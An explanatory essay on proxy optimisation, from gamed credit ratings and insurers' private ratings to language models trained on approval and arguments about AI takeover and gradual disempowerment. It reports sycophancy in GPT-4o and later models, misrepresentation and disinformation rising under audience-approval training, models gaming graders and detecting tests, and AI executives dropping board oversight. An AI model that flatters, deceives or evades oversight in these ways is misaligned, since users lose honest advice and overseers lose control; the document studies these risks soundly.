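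There is good evidence that ratings steered capital, that arrangers could build deals around the models, and that agencies bent their standards. It is less certain that this caused most of the bad lending. Optimism about house prices could have increased both demand for subprime loans and the agencies' confidence in them. If the extra lending also pushed up house prices, it helped create that optimism, but Foote and colleagues think financial innovation explains such beliefs no better than it explains the Dutch tulip bubble. The most plausible account is that mistaken beliefs about house prices came first, and the ratings then multiplied their effect by letting investors who were supposed to avoid risk finance subprime loans.

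### Taking ratings out of the rules

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 told US federal agencies to replace credit ratings in their rules with other tests of creditworthiness, and bank regulators removed ratings from their capital rules in 2013. According to *Economic Considerations in Litigation Against Credit Rating Agencies* (Zhou and Kumar, 2012), the Act also called for tighter regulation of rating agencies, more disclosure and legal liability for wrong ratings. Insurance Journal (2011) reported that the Act did little about the agencies' main conflict of interest, which is that the companies selling the debt pay for the ratings.

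US states regulate insurers, and the states' capital rules still depend on credit ratings. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which coordinates those rules, tightened the link. Until 2021, US life insurers' bonds fell into six risk categories, and every grade from AAA to A− required the same capital. Insurers could earn more by buying the riskiest bonds in each category, so the NAIC introduced 20 categories, one for each grade.

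The finer scale reduced that problem but made each step up the scale worth money. Under the old rules, $100 million of BB+ or BB− bonds required about $4.5 million of capital. Under the new ones, the BB+ bonds require $3.2 million and the BB− bonds $6.0 million. An insurer that holds BB− bonds can now cut its requirement almost in half by finding an agency that will grade them BB+.

### Private ratings held by life insurers

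A *private letter rating* makes such a search easier, because the agency shows the grade only to the party that paid for it and a few others, so outsiders can't check it. Life insurers' holdings of privately rated bonds grew tenfold to $478 billion by 2025, or 8% of the assets backing their ordinary policies. Insurers say that private ratings protect sensitive information. *Market Knows Best* (Drexler and Polacek, Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, 2026) tests whether that alone explains the growth. If it did, insurers that lost from the new capital rule should have used private ratings no more than insurers that gained. But large insurers facing bigger increases in required capital bought more privately rated bonds, starting in 2018, after the NAIC had announced the change.

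Privately rated bonds paid 1.26 percentage points more interest than similar bonds with the same public grade. Drexler and Polacek attribute this partly to the bonds being harder to sell and partly to a higher risk of default. Each year, 0.43% of privately rated investment-grade bonds defaulted, compared with 0.09% of publicly rated ones. Bonds below investment grade showed no such gap. These estimates rest on only 64 defaults among privately rated bonds. A bond counted as defaulted once it entered the lowest regulatory category, and a lenient agency might delay that step, so the true gap could be larger.

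The extra interest accounted for almost all of the difference in defaults, so buyers recognized the risk. During the CDO boom, by contrast, investors accepted too little interest. The problem here is the capital rule. An insurer can know that a bond is risky, collect the higher interest, and still hold only the capital meant for a safer one. Policyholders, few of whom will ever see the insurer's bond portfolio, bear the remaining risk.

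Investors also pay for some ratings. Before 2008, sellers of debt paid for generous grades, and many critics hoped that ratings paid for by investors would be stricter, as earlier research had found. But insurers that invest in debt also benefit from generous grades, because a better grade lowers their capital requirement, so shifting payment from sellers to insurers won't fix inflated ratings.

Aquilina, Garavito and colleagues (2025), in *The transformation of the life insurance industry*, published by the Bank for International Settlements, report that private ratings covered 23% of investments at US life insurers linked to private equity firms, compared with 8% at other US life insurers. They warn that the small agencies issuing most of these ratings may have a commercial incentive to give generous ratings. According to International Monetary Fund figures quoted by Institutional Investor,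 the three largest agencies rated about 1,000 private securities in both 2019 and 2023, while the number rated by specialised firms rose from roughly 2,000 to about 7,000.

Some of those firms dispute the criticism. In June 2026, researchers at Columbia Business School found that private ratings systematically understated risk, according to Bloomberg's *Inflated ‘Private’ Ratings Mask Credit Risk, Columbia Study Says* (2026). The rating agency KBRA replied that the study's model implied an industry-wide capital shortfall of only about $4 billion (Insurance Business, *KBRA disputes findings of Columbia private-credit risk paper*). The International Center for Law & Economics, which uses a narrow definition of private credit, also considers the exposure modest, at about 6% of life insurers' general assets (*Private Credit and Life-Insurer Solvency*). The NAIC's tighter solvency rules target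 a much larger $1.2 trillion in insurer private credit (Rodriguez, 2026, *NAIC targets $1.2 trillion in insurer private credit with tighter solvency rules*).

Financial firms are meanwhile designing products to suit the rules. *Buyout firms are slicing their debt* (Sellers, 2026) reports that private equity funds short of cash have begun to divide their debt into tranches to attract cautious insurers. Insurers are also buying rated note feeders, which turn a stake in a private fund into rated debt that they can hold with less capital. *Life insurers' fastest-growing private credit vehicle draws NAIC scrutiny* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that Moody's has warned that the credit risk of these structures is untested.

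The NAIC has been tightening its checks on private ratings. Since 2022 insurers have had to submit a report explaining the reasoning behind each one, and since 2024 a bond without that report can be treated as CCC, which requires capital of 23.8%. Drexler and Polacek found that by 2025 the capital change no longer predicted which large insurers held more privately rated bonds, which could mean the checks were working. But total holdings kept growing, and ownership by a private equity firm still predicted larger holdings.

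Since January 2026, regulators can also challenge a rating they consider unreasonable. Among other evidence, they may compare the bond's yield with the yields of bonds that other agencies have given the same grade. In the Chicago study, yields predicted defaults better than private ratings did, so this check is promising. However, part of the extra yield compensates investors for the difficulty of selling the bond, so a high yield is a reason to examine a rating but doesn't prove that it is inflated.

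## Language models trained to win approval, sales and votes

Arrangers of structured debt adjusted a deal until enough of it qualified for a AAA rating under the rating model. Developers of language models have automated that kind of adjustment. They score a model's replies, and training software adjusts the model so that later replies score higher. People want true and useful replies but often can't check for either quality, so part of the score comes from whether users liked the reply.

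A popular model also earns money that can pay for more training, so an amplifying loop is possible. The loop would need five links, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

1. The developer turns users' ratings into a reward. This is demonstrated, since OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has described doing it.
2. Training makes highly rewarded kinds of reply more common. This is also demonstrated, both by OpenAI's experience and by experiments.
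3. People choose models that were trained to please them. This is inferred, and the best test so far found no demand for extra flattery.
4. Users bring in revenue, which pays for computing power. OpenAI says this happens, and its figures are consistent with it.
5. The developer uses that computing power to train the next model on the same kind of approval. This is inferred.

### How ratings become a reward

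OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company fine-tunes a general model on good replies written by people or by other models, then applies *reinforcement learning*. In this second stage, the model answers prompts, several reward signals score the answers, and software adjusts the model to favor high-scoring ones. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. OpenAI chooses how much each signal counts, as Facebook does in its ranking formula.

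Users can't rate every answer a language model gives during training, so developers usually rely on a reward model, like those Kwa and colleagues examined, to estimate their ratings. This estimate, called a *learned reward*, is a proxy for approval, which is itself a proxy for usefulness.

Suppose a user shows the model a weak business plan. A frank reply scores 0.80 on the main signal, which reflects accuracy and helpfulness, and 0.60 on predicted user ratings. A flattering reply scores 0.75 on the main signal and 0.80 on predicted ratings. Which reply gets the higher total depends on how the two scores are weighted.

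| Weight of user ratings | Frank reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.780 | 0.755 |
| 20% | 0.760 | 0.760 |
| 30% | 0.740 | 0.765 |

At 30%, the flattering reply earns a reward only 0.025 higher than the other reply. But if each round of training multiplied the frequency of each kind of reply by its reward, as the budget rule did with activities X and Y, an even mix would become 58% flattering after 10 rounds and 97% after 100. Real training algorithms are more complicated, but they can also turn a small, steady advantage into a large change in behaviour.

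### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The update combined several changes, including fresher data, a different use of the chatbot's memory of the user, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

The updated model was noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that its answers were geared to pleasing users at the expense of honesty. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI acknowledged that this could endanger users' mental health.

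In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. An extract on the company's forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), adds that the replies had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". In a second account, published on 2 May, OpenAI said more specifically that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In the business plan example, this corresponds to moving down the table.

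OpenAI wrote that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable replies and had probably amplified the model's shift toward flattery. It called this an early assessment and reported no test of the same update without the new signal from thumbs ratings. The ratings are therefore a likely cause, but nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery they explain.

The update had passed OpenAI's checks. It generally scored well on standard sets of test prompts, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the release tests measured it. OpenAI gave the favourable numbers more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

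The user trial was badly suited to catching this fault because it relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A reply that won approval through flattery would do well in both training and the trial. Facebook had the same problem when it judged fixes to its engagement formula by their effect on engagement.

By Sunday 27 April, two days after completing the release, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about a day. The flattering model was in use for less than a week, too short for its popularity to affect the company's revenue or later models.

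OpenAI then changed its release checks, promising to treat problems with personality, reliability, deception and invented facts as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good and the evidence is only qualitative. It began adding tests for sycophancy, planned an optional early-testing phase, and said that testers' judgments would count for more. It also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which is still a form of approval but gives people time to find out whether the advice was good.

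### Flattery in the models of late 2026

Sycophancy persists in current language models. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested eight of them in conversations with a simulated user who sent five messages and kept pressing. In one example, a team leader insists without evidence that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. Failure rates across 390 scenarios ranged from 26.2% (Grok 4.6) to 64.4% (Gemini 3.8 Flash), and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra failed in 27.4%. The most common fault was giving up a well-supported position under pressure. In total, 94% of the failures came after the first reply, so a test with a single question would miss most of them.

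These percentages are too high to use as estimates for ordinary conversations, because Pulipaka and colleagues built each scenario twice and preferred the version on which a DeepSeek model failed. Anthropic studied conversations in which people asked its model Claude for personal guidance. According to a passage quoted by Willison (2026), an automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, where a reply is hard to check and the user may badly want agreement.

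Anthropic used this research to train newer models. Its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" since Sonnet 4.6, with a caveat about "wet blanket" replies. The caveat fits a trade-off that Pulipaka and colleagues measured when they instructed models to put accuracy first, which replaced one incomplete target with another. GPT-6 Astra's sycophancy rate fell from 27.4% to 3.1% and Gemini's from 64.4% to 7.4%. But in a separate set of 110 scenarios about acknowledging users' feelings, GPT-6 Astra's failure rate rose from 0.9% to 15.5% and Gemini's from 5.5% to 41.8%.

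A third prompt, which asked for both honesty and warmth, reduced sycophancy to 8.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 24.9% for Gemini without increasing coldness. Pulipaka and colleagues had tuned that prompt on their own benchmark, so it may work less well elsewhere. They write that nobody has established a way to fix sycophancy during training, since even carefully filtered training data can produce it. They advise against using their automated judge as a reward, because a model would then learn to satisfy the judge.

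Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent 102 models from 17 companies the same 60 opening messages, each from a user who was leaning one way on a decision. Averaged over the messages, every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. This tilt has shown no significant trend since 2024. A strong loop should have made each generation more flattering than the last, but developers were also working against sycophancy during this period, so the two pressures could have offset each other.

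The effect on people was milder than most experts had predicted. Conlon and Schwardmann gave about 1,500 participants ten decisions each, on matters such as investing, giving and forecasting. For each decision, participants chatted with an ordinary chatbot, with one told to be more sycophantic, or with neither. Compared with no chat, the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap between participants who leaned opposite ways by 0.22 standard deviations, though 82.3% of 249 surveyed researchers had expected it to push people further in the direction they already leaned. The more sycophantic chatbot barely narrowed the gap, but it did not widen it.

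Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery and discount it. That would explain why the ordinary chatbot still helped and an unexpectedly sycophantic one helped less. The chats in their study lasted about three minutes, so the result doesn't show what happens to someone who confides in a flattering model for months.

### Whether flattery brings in users and money

The same experiment is the best test of the third link. Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful on a five-point scale and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again, though that result is statistically weak. By comparison, they were more than 5 percentage points more likely to choose the newer of two OpenAI models again than the older one.

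People may still like some flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may already be close to the level users prefer. Demand would then push a blunt model toward flattery only up to that level, whereas activity X's share of the budget kept growing. A developer can still overshoot that level if it rewards individual replies that people enjoy in the moment.

The GPT-4o trial doesn't contradict this. The update its users liked contained several changes, and they may have liked it despite the flattery.

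The evidence on revenue and computing power comes mostly from OpenAI. The company's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* describes a "flywheel" in which computing power produces stronger models, which attract more users. eWeek's *OpenAI's Revenue Rises Via Compute Expansion* quotes Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, as saying, "Adoption drives revenue, and revenue funds the next wave of compute and innovation."

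Fortune (2026) gives her figures.

| Year | Annual recurring revenue | Computing capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $2 billion | 0.2 gigawatts |
| 2024 | $6 billion | 0.6 gigawatts |
| 2025 | more than $20 billion | about 1.9 gigawatts |

Revenue stayed at about $10 billion per gigawatt throughout, which is consistent with the flywheel. But revenue and computing capacity would rise together even if none of the new capacity went into training, because a company also needs more computers to answer more users' questions. The figures also don't show why users came. Most may have wanted a more capable model, in which case the loop rewards capability, and rewards flattery only where it happens to accompany capability.

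### Messages trained on simulated audiences

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested the second link directly by training models to win over an audience and then checking what else had changed. They used three tasks and two small open models with about 8 billion parameters each, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

- In *sales*, the model wrote a pitch from an Amazon description of an electronic product.
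- In *elections*, it wrote a campaign statement from a real candidate's biography.
- In *social media*, it wrote a post about a news article from CNN or the Daily Mail.

Each task had 1,024 items for training and 1,024 for testing. A third model, GPT-4o mini, simulated an audience of 20 people with different life stories. Each simulated person compared two messages at a time, wrote their thoughts and chose one. They did not see the source material, so a false claim could win votes with little risk of discovery.

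El and Zou tried two training methods. In *rejection fine-tuning*, the model wrote two messages, the audience voted, and the model trained on the winner and the reasoning behind it. *Text feedback* also trained the model to predict the audience's thoughts. Another model, GPT-4o, then checked the test messages for problems such as claims the source didn't support.

The win rates in the table compare each trained model with the same model before training, so 50% is a tie. The other rows give the percentage of messages with each problem. RFT stands for rejection fine-tuning and TF for text feedback.

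| | Qwen before | Qwen RFT | Qwen TF | Llama before | Llama RFT | Llama TF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: win rate | 50 | 50.1 | 50.5 | 50 | 56.3 | 55.9 |
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Elections: win rate | 50 | 52.4 | 53.0 | 50 | 54.2 | 54.9 |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7 | 7.0 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Elections: populism | 26.7 | 30.0 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 24.5 | 25.0 |
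| Social media: win rate | 50 | 55.4 | 57.5 | 50 | 52.8 | 52.4 |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 6.6 | 5.5 |
| Social media: harmful encouragement | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Problems became more common in 18 of the 20 comparisons, although the prompts told the models to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. Another wrote that a bombing had killed 80 people, while the article reported at least 78. Campaign statements that had praised a candidate as a defender of the Constitution began to attack the "radical progressive left".

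The study's best-known figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, is correct but represents an increase from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from Llama models trained in different ways. The model that gained 6.3 points misrepresented products in 2.41% of pitches, up from 2.28%, a difference smaller than the variation between repeated checks. The "sales" are pitches that a simulated shopper preferred, not actual purchases.

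Two results don't fit a simple tradeoff between honesty and success. Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate but barely more persuasive, and Llama's social media posts won more often while containing less disinformation. Training for an audience's approval may allow a model to become less truthful without always encouraging it to.

El and Zou repeated the experiments with an audience described by traits such as age, education and income instead of life stories. The models again won more contests, and misrepresentation and populism again rose, by 18.0% and 19.3% on average. But election disinformation did not change on average, and harmful encouragement fell slightly. The size of the harm evidently depends on the audience the model is trained to win over.

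The researchers also showed real people 925 pairs of product pitches by Llama, one written before training and one after training with text feedback, and asked them to choose one from each pair. People preferred the trained model's pitch 56.2% of the time, close to the 55.9% in simulation. In this task, training to please simulated shoppers also made the pitches more appealing to real people. The test doesn't show whether false claims helped, and people spending their own money might check the claims more carefully.

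The models' small size is a serious limit, because larger ones might follow the instruction to be truthful more reliably, or might get around it in subtler ways. El and Zou also don't report results for a model trained on randomly chosen messages, which would have shown how much of the change came from training to win votes and how much from fine-tuning of any kind. Each model went through only one round of training, against a fixed audience, so the "race to the bottom" that El and Zou warn of, in which rivals answer each other's exaggerations, is an inference from single rounds.

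Some companies already restrict this kind of training. When El and Zou tried to fine-tune GPT-4o mini on election material, OpenAI's service rejected the job. The researchers found no comparable restriction on training for sales or social media engagement.

### Documents rewritten for a machine ranker

People increasingly get recommendations and answers from AI systems that choose which web pages to cite, so authors also have a reason to write for language models, as publishers did for Facebook's feed. Writing for these models is called *generative engine optimisation*.

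Earlier research mostly studied what happens when the model changes and the scorer stays the same. In 2023, for instance, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton showed that training a model for too long on a learned reward eventually lowers its performance on a separate, more trusted reward. *CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) instead kept the ranking model fixed and changed the documents it ranked. It simulated 20 rounds of the following steps.

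1. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranks the 5 to 10 documents that compete to answer each query. It does this five times with the documents in a different order, and the software averages the results.
2. A statistical model compares the top 10% of documents with the rest on 25 features, such as length, number of paragraphs and density of citations. It picks the five features that best predict success.
3. GPT-5.4-mini rewrites about 29% of the losing documents to resemble the winners on those five features. Its instructions are to preserve the facts and invent nothing.
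4. Every fifth round, Claude Haiku 4.5 grades all the documents from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and usefulness.

Gao and colleagues ran the simulation five times, covering six subjects with 20 queries each. Their main measure is the correlation between a document's quality and its closeness to the winners' profile. A correlation of 1 would mean that the best documents were the ones most like the winners, and 0 would mean no connection.

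| Subject | Correlation, start → end | Average quality, start → end |
|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0.110 → 0.063 | 3.51 → 3.62 |
| Video games | 0.129 → 0.062 | 2.27 → 2.23 |
| Books | 0.022 → 0.004 | 3.02 → 2.84 |
| Web | 0.202 → 0.095 | 2.91 → 2.83 |
| News | 0.164 → 0.060 | 2.20 → 2.19 |
| Debate | 0.104 → 0.039 | 3.03 → 3.03 |

The correlation fell in all six subjects, by 0.068 on average. Quality changed little, and in retail it improved. The documents did not become noticeably more alike, although the "H" in CHASE stands for homogenisation. The main loss was that a good rank, already a weak sign of quality, became a weaker one.

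To test whether rewriting alone caused the decline, Gao and colleagues repeated the process with randomly chosen targets in three subjects. The correlation changed by +0.001 in retail, +0.014 in debate and −0.036 in news, compared with −0.047, −0.065 and −0.104 when documents followed the winners. El and Zou's experiments lack this kind of control. The control is less convincing for debate, where the random version started at only 0.009 and had almost no correlation to lose. The decline was also uneven. In news, the correlation was higher after 15 rounds (0.191) than at the start, so stopping the simulation there would have given the opposite result for that subject.

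The rewriting was probably more honest than much real marketing. An audit of 3,472 rewrites found invented material in 3.4% of them, and the rate of problems did not grow over time. But inventions can accumulate, because the instructions for each rewrite require preserving the document's existing claims. A document that never wins is rewritten about six times in 20 rounds. If each rewrite carries an independent 3.4% risk, about one in five such documents would acquire an invention.

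Authors in the simulation could also see what wins more clearly than real authors can, and they ignored their rivals' plans. The ranker never changed, whereas a real company could retrain it once the winning features stopped predicting quality. Winning also gave authors no resources for writing more, so the simulation includes a supply response but no reinvestment. A website that earns advertising income from visits would have both.

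## Predictions of the same process across a whole economy

Companies and governments, unlike the authors in the document simulation, gain money, staff and influence when they do well on a measure, and they can use these to do better next time. Paul Christiano, Andrew Critch, and Jan Kulveit and colleagues have each predicted that AI could drive this process across whole economies until people lose control of them. Nobody has observed such an outcome, so the case for it rests mainly on argument, supported by a few models and early measurements.

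### Christiano on easily measured goals

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano contrasts easily measured goals, such as reducing reported crime, with the harder goals behind them, such as preventing crime. Trial and error works well for easily measured goals. For example, a campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep whatever works. Helping Bob decide whether Alice deserves his vote is harder because it requires understanding the kind of society he wants.

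1. Trial and error works best on goals that people can measure soon after acting.
2. Machine learning strengthens trial and error much more than it strengthens human reasoning about what to want.
3. Countries that hold back fall behind economically and militarily.

*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* summarises the second premise as the claim that the gap between easy and hard goals is much larger for machine learning than for people and their institutions. If the gap were the same, AI would speed up progress on both kinds of goal.

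Companies' resources compound as they reinvest their profits, and Christiano expects them to end up earning much of that profit by manipulating consumers and capturing regulators. Investors who try to do good with the money will, he predicts, get advisers who merely convince them that they have had an effect. For a while, people notice such failures, choose better proxies and ban the worst abuses. But as the economy becomes more complex, fixing the failures also requires trial and error guided by its own measurable target. Large reforms then meet resistance from "millions of optimizers pursuing simple goals". Christiano said in a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP that once people have delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI employees, almost everyone doing anything in the world, counting the AIs, will oppose going back.

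This argument would be weaker if institutions kept replacing failed targets as AI grew stronger, or if AI became as good at helping people judge long-term questions as at persuading them. Advertisers did replace a failed target when they stopped buying space on made-for-advertising sites, but they were losing their own money.

The second half of the essay describes a more sudden failure. Training keeps whatever scores well, and a system that seeks influence for its own ends would score well because good scores bring influence. If developers give more power to systems that seem well behaved, seeming well behaved becomes the best way to gain power.

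Christiano's recent warnings combine the two halves of his 2019 essay. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that in November 2026 he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. This is the essay's gap between a proxy and its goal, now inside the training process. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports him saying that models can also detect tests and adjust their behaviour, which is closer to the essay's second half. He expects better graders to help only for the next few generations of models (Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*), much as he had expected better proxies to work only for a while.

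### Critch's production web

The sudden failure Christiano describes depends on AI systems that seek influence. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes how people could lose control without such systems. In his main story, companies adopt software that recommends more profitable decisions, and managers let it take over their jobs. Companies that automate less fall behind. The most automated companies, which are in materials, property, construction and utilities, begin to trade mainly with each other. With robots and flexible factories, they form a "production web" that needs nothing from anyone outside it.

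People benefit at first because the web sells them goods very cheaply. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or just keeping them content. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the web is too well defended and too necessary to daily life to shut down. It gradually uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't.

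Critch retells the story with engineers automated before managers, and with banks that automate instead of being bypassed. The ending stays the same because competition rewards faster production, whoever carries out each step. He calls this a *robust agent-agnostic process*. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. The group gets there regardless of who leads, and members who wander off rejoin it. So correcting one company would achieve little while the competition continues.

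The story assumes that automated companies outcompete the rest, that they can supply one another with everything they need, and that owners and governments fail to agree on a slower pace. Their resources compound when they reinvest in each other's factories and in better management software. The story would be less plausible if highly automated companies kept paying their owners and obeying regulators without losing business to less scrupulous rivals, or if competitors made a lasting agreement to limit automation.

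### Whether loyal systems would prevent it

Christiano replied to Critch that an *aligned* system, one that tries to do what its owner wants, would not behave this way. An aligned company would also automate fully, trade with other automated companies and produce as efficiently as possible, but it would then give the proceeds to its shareholders. If food or oxygen ran short, it would work as hard to secure them as it had worked to build factories. He said the main mystery of the story is why the shareholders lose everything.

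Critch answered that the boards give up control themselves. At first, each automated chief executive meets its board regularly to check that it is doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so each board drops them, though it wishes the other boards would keep theirs.

An example with invented numbers shows how loyalty can lead there. Two rival companies each earn their owners $10 million if both keep the meetings, and $6 million if both drop them. If only one drops them, it earns $12 million and its rival earns $3 million. Whatever the rival does, a loyal executive earns the owners more by dropping the meetings, so both companies end up with $6 million. A binding agreement to keep the meetings would earn each company $4 million more, so loyal executives would have good reason to propose one. Critch expects the bargaining to fail, partly because antitrust law restricts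 agreements between competitors.

Some of the dispute is about what "alignment" means. Christiano would call an executive misaligned if it kept its board happy from day to day while drifting away from what the board wanted. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree and thinks competition gradually reduces it. The substantive disagreement is about how much a company or country loses by continuing to serve people.

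Christiano thinks a group that reinvests slightly less than others loses very little. He estimated that if everyone else reinvests 99% of their income and one group reinvests 95%, the group's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If everyone earns the same return, the share would fall by about a third. The table extends the calculation to groups that spend more on people, assuming that each group is a small part of the economy.

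| Income spent on people instead of reinvested | Share of the economy, compared with the start | Group's wealth, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 91% | 9,100 times |
| 5% | 69% | 6,900 times |
| 20% | 17% | 1,700 times |
| 50% | 1% | 105 times |

The outcome depends heavily on the cost. A group that spends 5% of its income keeps most of its position, while one that spends half nearly disappears as an economic power, though it is still about 100 times richer than before. A shrinking share harms a group if rivals can take its property or outbid it for things in fixed supply, such as land and water. The fixed-budget theorem applies to the second case. Christiano named war and insecure property rights as the most likely ways for such competition to hurt people.

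Another participant in the exchange argued that a few governments hold most of the power needed to stop a race, and that loyal AI advisers would warn their leaders of approaching extinction. Critch was less confident. In 2021, he personally estimated at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures will gradually give up control of their technology until humanity dies out this century, and at most about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single system.

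Christiano's argument about shareholders is stronger than Critch's, because Critch never shows why a company that remained loyal would stop paying them. But Christiano's reply depends on developers being able to make systems loyal, which he does not take for granted, and it barely addresses people who own no shares.

### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures have served human interests only because they needed people to take part. Companies need workers, governments need the taxes those workers pay, and cultures need people to make and share things. If AI does all this better and more cheaply, these institutions can grow without serving human interests.

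The argument rests on three assumptions: AI will become a better substitute for people in almost every role, including decision-making and companionship; institutions treat people well mainly because they need them; and institutions that keep people in their roles will lose out to those that don't. It does not require an AI system that seeks power.

The process amplifies itself as institutions influence one another. A company that replaces workers with AI gains money, and uses some of it to influence laws and public opinion in favour of further replacement. That makes it harder for voters to protect their incomes through the state, and weakens resistance rooted in a shared culture. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough to stop the process, and that nobody has a plausible plan for doing so.

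Christiano's reply only partly applies to this version. Companies, ministries and other organisations deploy most AI, so a perfectly loyal system would usually serve an organisation, which may care about people less than it appears to. Giving everyone a loyal AI representative might not help either. In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of the paper's authors wrote that the main question is whether collective problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together. AI diplomats might end an arms race, or they might compete to make threats that rule out a settlement. The author was unsure of the answer.

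The clearest evidence against the argument would be institutions that kept serving people after they stopped needing their work. States that live on oil income are the closest test of this. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) cites Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as places where governments lost the incentive to look after their citizens, and proposes taxing AI use before other governments lose it too. But its claim that most people in these countries live in abject poverty is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, which have given their citizens jobs and subsidies but little say in government. Norway also has large oil revenues and remains a democracy, though it was one before it found oil, and it still depends on taxing its workers. Oil states therefore give some support to the prediction that people will lose political influence, but much less to the prediction that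 they will end up poor.

### Customers, owners, laws and votes

Critch's companies sell to each other, so they can prosper while everyone else loses their income. Governments and a small group of rich owners could also buy much of what companies make. A common economic objection is that companies need ordinary consumers with money to spend. These other buyers make that need a weaker safeguard than it seems, although investment must eventually produce something that somebody wants.

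Rob Wiblin asked David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, why people would become poorer if they own all the AIs and receive the profits. Sceptics add that anyone can buy an index fund, and that governments can tax AI companies and share out the money. Kulveit's side replies that it is hard to buy a representative slice of an economy that AI is transforming. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) models how this difficulty can leave households poorer even as total consumption grows. Households own public shares, while a separate group owns the private AI capital. A sudden advance in AI raises total consumption but cuts the households' share of it. If the total triples and their share drops from 60% to 30%, households consume 50% more than before. If their share drops to 15%, they consume 25% less.

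Antitrust law offers little protection in Critch's story. US courts usually apply the *consumer welfare standard*, under which they judge whether a company's conduct harms consumers, for instance by raising prices. Companies that sell abundant goods very cheaply would pass that test while becoming impossible to control. Legislators could adopt a different test, but voters would be enjoying the low prices at the time.

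Political control is the strongest of these safeguards because it does not depend on owning anything. *How to Count AIs* (2026) considers the objection that its proposed legal form for AI agents, the "A-corp", would speed up disempowerment. It answers that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, and that governments can redistribute the gains to those who lose their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that these rights will remain effective once governments no longer depend on citizens. Their doubt is a reason to tax and redistribute early, while governments still depend on voters, but it doesn't show that voters will fail to act.

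In a sociological critique, *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse and show society sliding toward catastrophe without serious opposition. In practice, people organise, strike, campaign and fight over new technology, often because of what they expect it to do. Such conflict could stop the process or change its course in ways nobody predicted. This is a fair criticism of any claim that disempowerment is inevitable. It is weaker against Christiano, who expected popular pushes for reform but thought most would be badly directed.

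Others doubt that losing control is always bad. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, so handing decisions to aligned AI could lead to better decisions and even increase people's effective control. It also suggests that people could fix problems as they appear, and rates such outcomes about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Fixing problems later works only if people can still notice them and take decisions back, which Christiano and Kulveit and colleagues dispute.

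### Attempts to model and measure the loss of influence

Several economic models assume *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do most human work. *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) defines human economic power as people's share of all labour income, counting what AGI earns:

human economic power = people's labour income / (people's labour income + AGI's labour income)

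If people and AGI each earn $50 billion, the measure, which is people's share of their combined earnings, is 50%. If AGI's earnings then rise to $450 billion and people's stay the same, it falls to 10%, although nobody earns less. The measure also leaves out ownership and votes. The model assumes that human wages fall exponentially as AGI labour grows, so the collapse of human power follows from that assumption and is not a finding.

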